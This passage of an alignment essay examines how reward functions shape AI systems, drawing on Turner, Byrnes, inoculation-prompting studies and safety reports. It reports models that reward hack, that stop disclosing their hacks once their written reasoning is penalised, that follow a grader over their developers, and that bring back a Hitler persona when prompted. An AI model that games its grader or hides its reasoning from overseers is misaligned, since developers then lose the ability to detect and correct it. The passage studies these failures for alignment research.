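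In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner criticizes the division. He objects to the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want, training the system with it, and getting the system to care only about that objective. He thinks each step includes something unnecessary or needlessly difficult.

Turner's main argument uses the example of developers who want an AI that makes diamonds, and who train it to find plans that a grader will judge to produce many diamonds. If this training succeeds completely, the AI cares about the grader's judgments, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The developers then have to build a grader that a very capable system can't fool. Turner is 95% confident that any grader they build will give high scores to some plans for reasons unrelated to diamonds. He would rather train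 the AI to care about diamonds directly.

He compares the training objective to a chisel, which can carve a statue without looking like one. He also points out that people, the only known example of minds with human values, did not get those values by learning to care only about a perfect grader's output.

The theorem about hackable proxies supports part of this argument. If Alice wants a function that is safe under any amount of optimisation by any policy, it has to rank every policy exactly as she does, and nobody knows how to write one for a realistic task. But the theorem doesn't show that Turner's alternative is easier. One critic of the essay agreed that training forms habits in a network instead of installing the training objective, and concluded that developers have even less control over the result than they thought.

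Another critic argued that even if reward works like a chisel, shaping the AI's values, the grader must be reliable, because the AI keeps meeting new situations as training continues. If the AI hides a diamond from the evaluation system, the grader may give the wrong reward, and that reward will change what the AI values. Turner replied that only the rewards the AI receives matter, not the highest score the function could give to a plan that is never carried out. This reduces what the grader has to do, but the grader must still be right about whatever happens in training, including whatever the AI learns to do there.

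The division is easier to defend as a way to diagnose failures than as a plan. If a system behaves badly after training, developers can check whether the training objective would have scored the behaviour highly. If so, they should look at the objective, and if not, at what the system learned. The two designers in the coin example would get different answers for identical agents. Both answers are useful, because only the second designer has an error in his reward function, which will cause trouble whenever he uses it again. Christiano, whom Turner quotes, also limits what the division can do. He doesn't think one can generally look at a system and separate its outer alignment from its inner alignment, and he mostly uses the terms for a particular two-step strategy.

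Solving both problems would be enough to give Alice a robot that pursues what she wants, but she may not need to solve either. Suppose her function still rewards refilling the bin, but the robot never discovers the trick because it has learned to pursue clear floors. The office is clean even though the function doesn't match her intention and the robot's goal doesn't match the function.

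## How each view would have us specify goals

Alice's office stayed clean only because the robot never learned that refilling the bin earns points. If she doesn't want to rely on luck, she has to decide what to work on, which depends on what she thinks her reward function is.

### Checking the function before training

If the reward function is an instruction, the designer's job is to write it correctly. She can do much of this before training anything. She lists a few ways an afternoon could go, ranks them, and then calculates the return her function gives each one to check that the order matches. Knox did this kind of check by comparing a crashed car with a parked one.

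Suppose the robot bins 40 pieces in an afternoon, for 1 point each, and loses 100 points if it breaks the vase in the hall. A clean office with the vase intact scores 40, an afternoon in the cupboard scores 0, and a clean office with a broken vase scores −60. Alice agrees with that order. But she should also ask how much risk the function would accept. If p is the chance of a breakage, working scores higher than staying in the cupboard whenever

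40 − 100p > 0

so the function would send the robot out with any risk below 40%. If Alice would keep it in the cupboard once the risk passed 1%, the penalty has to be 40/0.01 = 4,000. She might have chosen 100 because it sounded like a lot.

Alice can then score afternoons in which the robot might exploit the reward function. If it tips out the bin and refills it once, it earns 80 points for the same floor that should earn 40. Subtracting a point for every piece that leaves the bin removes the extra 40 points. But a robot that tears a newspaper into 20 pieces still earns 20 points where it should earn 1, and Alice will catch this only if she thinks of it.

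The checks take little effort, though the driving functions Knox examined suggest that designers often skip them. Passing them doesn't guarantee much, because a function can pass any finite list of comparisons and still rank other policies wrongly. The checks also test only the function, not what the agent learns from it. The first designer's function in the coin game would have passed, but her agent still ran past the coin.

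### Keeping the evidence usable

On the evidential view, the reward function only has to be usable evidence of what Alice wants, as in inverse reward design. She should therefore tell the robot which rooms she had in mind when she wrote the function, and give it a way to ask her questions. She should also look for systematic errors, because more data of the same kind won't correct them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It adds labels about the evaluation to the training data, so that a model can learn how a weak evaluation relates to the behaviour the developers want, instead of treating every score as an accurate measure of that behaviour. The paper presents its two deliberately small experiments only as initial evidence.

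Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies AI that would learn the way brains do, doubts that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning helps with the systems that worry him. A system that builds its picture of the world from scratch has no label on the part that represents a particular person, say Alice, so its designers can't simply make "what Alice wants" its goal. He is also unsure that a very powerful AI would be safe if it wanted whatever one person wants right now. He calls this a hot take and isn't fully confident of it.

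Developers can also spoil good evidence by training on it. A language model's written reasoning helps them see how it reached an answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

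During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end.

If there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the 26% is a rise in their number, the total grows to 1,260. Silent hacks rise from 112 to about 459, while hacks that the model mentions fall from 888 to about 801. The reasoning had become so misleading that an overseer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

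In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty had reduced such mentions, although it is only one comparison. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Whoever set the penalty meant "don't take shortcuts", and a check like Alice's might well have approved it, since a solution without shortcuts does score better than one with them. But the model could also avoid the penalty by leaving something out of its reasoning. To foresee that, a designer has to ask how the penalty will change the model, which is the first question to ask under the causal view.

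### Predicting what a reward will produce

Byrnes offers a rough guide for language models, in which each kind of training signal tends to produce its own kind of misbehaviour.

| Training signal | Misbehaviour that Byrnes expects |
|---|---|
| Imitating human text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite |
| Approval from people | Flattery |
| An automatic checker, such as a set of software tests | Ruthless, literal-minded pursuit of a pass |
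| Approval from another language model | Trickery, wherever the judge is easy to fool |

He presents this as a rule of thumb and says he relies on other people's reports of how the models behave. It is at least the right kind of claim for the causal view, because it could turn out to be false. But it leaves out what the model was told while it earned the reward, which matters a good deal.

Inoculation prompting makes use of this. Developers keep the flawed training signal but change the instructions during training to permit, or even request, the behaviour they don't want. They remove that permission after training. Two groups developed the method at the same time.

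*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest demonstration. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the researchers added it to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

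Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces how much training changes the model as a whole. The corridor example shows how this could work. The robot's first reward for turning left raised the logit by 0.05. If an instruction to turn left had already made that turn 99% likely, the same reward would have raised the logit by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001. Training on example answers follows the same formula, as though every example had earned a reward of 1.

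The content of the instruction matters, as this explanation predicts. Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code. An instruction that mentioned errors in the code reduced this effect, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code didn't. They also tried an instruction that would elicit the habit only if the model knew a certain invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

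In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. When trained with a suitable instruction to write that sort of code, the model later hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained without one. With two of the four instructions, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a hack. They think the model learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples.

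The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no instruction drew out any hacking, so developers could not have used this measure to choose one. Small changes in wording could also make the method much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against flattery, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" did much worse. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name before training.

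### The same reward with permission

Both of these studies used example answers, so they involved no reward function. The most important test with rewards came from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways, and inoculation reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%.

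*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes such a permission in another reinforcement learning experiment. The researchers told the model that it was in training, that some tasks might have loopholes, and that it should exploit them whenever it could because this would help the developers find the weak tasks. The paper also found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which Højmark and colleagues had used to change o3's beliefs about its grader, did not inoculate a model against the wider effects of reward hacking.

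A hack that passes the tests earns the same reward with or without the permission. If the results still differ this much, the reward function alone can't determine what a model learns to pursue. That is good evidence for the causal view over the textbook one. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that the permission breaks this association.

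Permission to hack also means that the model is rewarded for following its user's instructions rather than for disobeying them. Wichers and colleagues describe this as changing the instructions to match the training signal, instead of changing the signal to match the instructions. Alice could do the same by telling her robot, during training only, to get as many points as possible from the bin. An evidential reader would add that the permission explains the hack away, so the hack is no longer evidence of what the model should want elsewhere.

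Alexander Turner, who holds the causal view, wrote another study of this kind with Ariana Azarbal and others. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they showed that inoculation during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking itself. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the method, called recontextualisation, the researchers collect answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model as though it had given them under instructions that permit misbehaviour, so that it learns to behave well under those instructions too.

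In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the training prompt hinted at it, but almost never after the researchers removed the hint. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so this limit matters in practice.

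### Behaviour that comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In their most striking test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those 90 examples. They inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when the prompt left out that instruction. Including it raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the 31% seen without inoculation.

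The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the Hitler persona back in some of the models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply learns that it had permission, since this prompt forbade the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. An instruction and its negation could easily produce similar internal states.

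Changing the stage of training doesn't remove the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties the unwanted behaviour to an invented word, which the model learns between pretraining and later training. The behaviour returned when prompts contained the word, and often also when they negated the instruction or used ordinary synonyms instead.

These results may overstate the danger for Anthropic's models. Dubiński and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. When they trained GPT-4.1 on false answers that it had written itself, the training instruction produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Including written reasoning also helped. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without reasoning and 3.1% when the training data included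 another model's full reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues also think that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than a Nazi persona, because models associate it less strongly with evil. However, Anthropic's evaluations left out the training instruction, so the 75 to 90% reduction doesn't show how the models would behave if something in a prompt resembled it.

A designer who takes the descriptive view would judge the finished model by what it does, but tests can easily miss misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions, but the figure rose to 25% when they asked it to put its answers into a template that looked like Python code. Another model, trained on a mixture in which only the fish recipes were poisonous, answered normally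 when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A tester who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to think of fishing. Developers should therefore keep records of how a model was trained and test it in situations that resemble its training, as well as in ordinary ones.

### A field of reward function design

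Byrnes thinks that researchers have hardly begun to predict what different reward functions would produce in very capable agents. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the function can produce a completely different agent. For example, reversing the signs of AlphaZero's rewards would have produced a program that was superhuman at losing. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where many people study how reward signals change the brain and very few study what triggers those signals.

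He wants a field devoted to this question, and he would start by studying people. The brain's rewards lead at least some people to feel compassion and follow norms, so a reward function that does this seems to exist. He doesn't claim to know how it works. He is also concerned with future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he considers today's language models a different and easier problem.

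Byrnes mainly suggests that a reward should depend on what an agent thinks as well as what it does. Almost all reward functions score only an agent's visible behaviour. Such a function can penalise only the lies that somebody catches, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He thinks that human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. People can feel proud, for instance, just by imagining that someone they admire would approve of them. A reward that responded to an agent's thoughts could in principle distinguish honesty from successful lying.

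Byrnes's approach may run into a problem seen in Google's training run, where a penalty depended on something like the model's thoughts and the model stopped writing them down. Byrnes would have the reward depend on internal activity rather than written text, but an agent might still learn to represent its plans in a form that the reward function doesn't recognise.

Byrnes also warns against relying too much on flexible reward functions, which designers or users can adjust as they go. If every available setting leads to a dangerous agent, choosing among them doesn't help. He accepts that even a good design might have settings that nobody could find without trial and error.

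One reader suggested that the field should also study designs for useful agents that would let people shut them down, and noted that these designs require an agent that actually maximises its reward. Byrnes replied that designing a reward function and designing a motivation are separate jobs. A reward function has to be working code, whereas people usually describe motivations in words, without specifying how a program would recognise, say, a human being. He then asked why somebody who had written the motivation perfectly in code would use reward at all. They could remove the reinforcement learning and give the code directly to a planning program, which would avoid the risk that the agent learns to want something else.

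This is a strong objection to using reward to give a system a goal that we can already state exactly. Reward would still be useful for teaching skill. Winning at Go is easy to define in code, but AlphaZero can't search to the end of most games, so it has to estimate which positions are good, and it learns to do that from game results.

Most designers are in Alice's position, though. She can recognize a clean room, but she can't write code that picks out clean rooms among the futures a planner predicts. Reward lets her use her judgement without defining "clean", because she can score the room after the robot has finished. But she no longer controls exactly what the robot learns from her scores.

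### Standards written in words

Developers of language models also use ordinary language to state standards that they can't turn into code. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and generally ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Both documents fit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to judge AI systems by the norms of a role.

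These texts are prescriptions, and a model that breaks them is at fault however much reward it earned. Reward is then one way to make the model follow them, and it may not be the main one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and from training on example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim this holds for other companies' models and says it could change in later versions of Gemini.

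A text can also express distinctions that a single number can't. It can permit several answers without ranking them, or give one consideration strict priority over another. But when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to follow the text, they have to convert it back into numbers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and a reward model learns from its choices.

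Scoring answers against the text can lose some of its meaning. Suppose the text gives honesty strict priority over helpfulness, and a grader marks each out of 10, then counts honesty three times. An answer with 9 for honesty and 10 for helpfulness gets 37 points, while one with 10 for honesty and 6 for helpfulness gets 36, even though the second is better under the text. Raising the weight on honesty makes such reversals rarer, but no finite weight rules them out if the marks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

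A written standard does move much of the problem to the grader, which also has to interpret the words. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that it matters whether developers ask the grader to check an answer for particular features or to judge whether it breaks the rule. A model may then learn the grader's interpretation instead of the text, much as the late version of o3 usually followed the grader over OpenAI's leadership.

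The problem may be easier when a language model judges the answers. Byrnes doesn't expect such a judge to produce the literal-minded misbehaviour that automatic checkers do, because it can roughly follow the common-sense intention of an instruction. A judge given the instruction "keep the office tidy" would probably give no credit for refilling the bin. He expects trouble on hard tasks, where the judge makes mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit. People would also find it hardest to check the judge on those tasks.

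The other advantage is that the text can stay the same when the grader makes a mistake. Suppose Alice gives up counting pieces and writes a note asking for a clean floor with nothing hidden. A language model scores the robot using the note and a photograph of the room. If the robot gets full marks after pushing the rubbish behind the curtain, Alice can keep the note, but she needs a second camera or a grader that checks behind curtains.
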